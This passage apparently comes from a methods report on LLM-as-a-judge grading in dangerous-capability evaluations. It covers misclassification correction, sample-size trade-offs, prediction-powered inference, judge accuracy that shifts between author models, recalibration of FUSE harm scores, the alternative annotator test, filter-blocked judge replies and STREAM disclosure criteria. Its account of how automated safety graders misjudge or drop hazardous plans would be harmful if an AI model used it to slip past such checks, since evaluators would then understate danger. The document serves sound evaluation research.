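If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true share of sound plans. Sensitivity is the share of sound plans that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of flawed plans that it fails. The judge's passes consist of the sound plans it rightly passes and the flawed plans it wrongly passes:

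observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the example passed 51% of all plans, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The formula gives (0.51 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.20, which is the true share. The "true" share is the share that experts would have reported, so if the experts are wrong about which plans would work, the corrected share is wrong too.

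*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It works only if the judge does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. For a judge that guesses, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also give impossible answers. The example judge wrongly passes 40% of flawed plans, so if it passed only 35% of a new set, the corrected rate would be negative. Researchers usually report zero in such cases.

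### How many plans do experts have to grade?

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from plans that experts have graded, and with few such plans the corrected rate is very uncertain. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here r is the judge's pass rate on n plans, t is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of flawed and sound plans that experts graded. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 plans and experts grade another 50, finding 40 flawed and 10 sound. The margin of error would be about 23 percentage points, so the evaluator would know only that between 0 and 43% of the plans are sound. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often the judge passes flawed plans, so grading more flawed plans helps most. Lee and colleagues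 suggest a small pilot, with about ten plans of each kind, to decide how to divide the rest of the experts' work.

If the plans the experts graded are a random sample from the new model, the experts' grades alone give a better estimate than the formula. Ten sound plans out of 50 is 20%, with a margin of error of 11 points. The formula divides by 0.55, which nearly doubles every error in the judge's figures and outweighs the benefit of 1,000 extra plans. With a more accurate judge, the formula would give the better estimate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, its margin would be about 7 points.

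Prediction-powered inference uses both sets of grades in a different way. It starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it for any luck in which plans they happened to read:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all plans − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose experts find 12 sound plans in a sample of 50, or 24%. The judge passes 54% of the same sample but 51% of the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The correction is this three-point gap multiplied by a weight, λ, which depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. For the example judge, λ is about 0.34, so the estimate drops by about one point to 23%. If the judge's verdicts don't track the experts' at all, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the experts' rate.

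The table compares the margins of error, in percentage points, when the judge from the example grades 1,000 further plans.

| Plans graded by experts | Correction formula | Experts' grades alone | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.3 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 12.6 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

With 50 expert grades, the judge's 1,000 verdicts are about as useful as 11 more expert-graded plans. A judge this weak hardly reduces the need for experts, though a more accurate one would save more of their time.

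### What happens when the author model changes

The formula's main advantage is that it can use expert grades from an earlier test, so the evaluator doesn't have to pay for new ones with every model. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid if the new model writes more or fewer sound plans than the old one. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity have to stay the same, and they can change when a new model makes new kinds of error.

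Suppose a new model's fatal errors are subtler, and the judge's specificity on them drops from 0.60 to 0.40. The share of sound plans is still 20%, but the judge now passes 67% of all plans. If the evaluator still uses the old specificity, the formula gives (0.67 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55, or 49%. The evaluator would report that the share of sound plans had more than doubled, when only the judge's accuracy had changed. If the new model's errors are instead easier to spot and specificity rises to 0.75, the judge passes 39% of the plans and the corrected rate falls slightly below zero. The evaluator would then miss a real danger.

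*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can vary this much between author models. Two judges graded the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to harmless exam questions. The table shows sensitivity + specificity − 1, which the formula divides by. This number is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

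| Judge | Mathematics, Gemma's answers | Mathematics, Qwen's answers | Biology, Gemma's answers | Biology, Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the differences between author models could be due to chance. In biology, both judges were far better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and Mistral Large's result on Gemma's answers, 0.09, is compatible with guessing. At that value, an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of almost 11 points in the corrected rate. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In simulations, a large enough difference between author models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

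Fiedler advises evaluators to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each author model before using the same correction for several models. This check takes up much of the expert time that a shared correction would save. Prediction-powered inference doesn't offer that saving, because it needs expert grades for plans from every model it evaluates.

Researchers sometimes have to correct a judge's results using error rates measured on a different kind of material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether pairs taken from different reviewers' reports on scientific papers were similar. The researchers estimated its sensitivity (0.871) from 70 pairs and its specificity (0.968) from 94, then used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The full set included pairs in which both reviewers were human, but the two smaller sets did not. The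 researchers describe the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested. An evaluator who reuses a correction on a new author model makes the same kind of assumption.

### Recalibrating FUSE's scores

When a judge gives scores instead of passes and failures, the evaluator can fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expert scores. Jin and colleagues did this for FUSE's harm test, using isotonic calibration on the 50 answers their experts had graded. This method finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down, so a higher score from the judge never becomes a lower corrected score.

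Recalibration lowered the 12 models' average harm scores from a range of 69 to 78 to a range of 51.5 to 56.1. The models' order stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the old and new averages. If an average of 60 or more marked a model as dangerous, all 12 would count as dangerous before recalibration and none would afterwards.

The new scores are still rough. In the sample that the experts graded, the judge's average score was 60, well below the average for any of the 12 models, so the top of the curve may depend on fairly few answers. The correction uses the same curve for every author model, so it can't remove the extra points the judge gives GPT models. It also shrank the gap between the highest and lowest model from 8.6 points to 4.6, so small errors matter more. Jin and colleagues report the uncorrected scores as their main results.

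### Can the judge replace an expert?

The alternative annotator test adds a pass mark to the comparison that leaves out one expert at a time. For each answer, the judge wins if its score is closer to the other experts' average than the left-out expert's. The evaluator then tests, for each left-out expert, whether the judge wins significantly more often than it loses. The judge passes if it does so against at least half of the experts.

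Fan and colleagues used the test to check the panel that graded their law exams. Three legal experts independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. The panel beat the three experts on 36, 34 and 37 of the answers respectively, and all three results were statistically significant. The test allows researchers to give the panel an advantage, but they gave it none.

The panel had some advantages over the experts. It combined three judges but was compared with one expert at a time. Fan and colleagues had also designed its instructions around model answers by law professors, and nobody can supply such answers for an unfamiliar attack plan. Finally, the test becomes easier the more the experts disagree, and these experts' scores differed from one another's by almost 2 points on average.

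A judge can pass the test and still be unsafe for deciding whether a plan reaches a threshold. If experts typically differ by 2 points, a judge that scores every plan 1 point too high could win most of its comparisons. With a threshold of 5, it would also give a qualifying score to every plan that deserves a 4. The test therefore supports replacing one of several graders with the judge, but the evaluator still has to check how far the judge's scores are off near the threshold.

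### When the judge returns no score

A judge may refuse to grade a hazardous plan, or the company that runs it may block the exchange. In FUSE's defence test, Jin and colleagues found that three Claude Opus models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of turns. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did so in 15% to 28%, and the other seven models in less than 3%. Jin and colleagues think a filter outside the model caused the Claude models' empty replies.

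A judge from the same company could trigger the same filter, because it has to read the whole plan or dialogue. Jin and colleagues count the judge's reply separately when their software can't find the scores in it, but they don't report how many of these there were.

Missing scores are unlikely to be random. A filter is more likely to block an explicit, detailed plan than a vague one, so leaving out the blocked plans would make a model look less dangerous. FUSE's results for author models show how large the effect can be. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest expected harm of the 12 models when Jin and colleagues counted empty replies as harmless, but the highest when they assumed that the missing replies would have been as harmful as the model's other answers. An evaluator whose judge returns no score for some plans can avoid both assumptions by sending those plans to experts.

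### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can judge these corrections only if evaluators publish how they graded. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has three criteria for automated grading. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting the criterion in full.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
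| The judge | Name the underlying model | Describe any fine-tuning or other changes |
| The grading process | Describe the rubric, the instructions and how the judge assessed answers | Give an example prompt, with redactions if necessary, and state whether the judge graded answers several times and how the evaluator combined the scores |
| Validation | State whether the evaluator compared the judge with experts, another judge or neither, and describe any experts | Give a measure of agreement and state whether the comparison covered all answers or only some, or explain why there was no comparison |

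Under a separate criterion, developers report which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Choosing the scores in advance makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the judge's scores. Developers can withhold sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it received them.

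STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer can earn full marks with a poor judge by describing it completely. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of good validation, three experts grade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. A judge can correlate well with experts while consistently scoring higher or lower than they do. For a threshold decision, readers would therefore also need to know the size of that offset near the threshold, and how many sound plans and how many flawed plans the judge passed. If 5% of the responses were sound plans, the experts' sample would contain only about ten of them. Even if the judge passed all ten, it could be failing up to a quarter of the sound plans in the full test.
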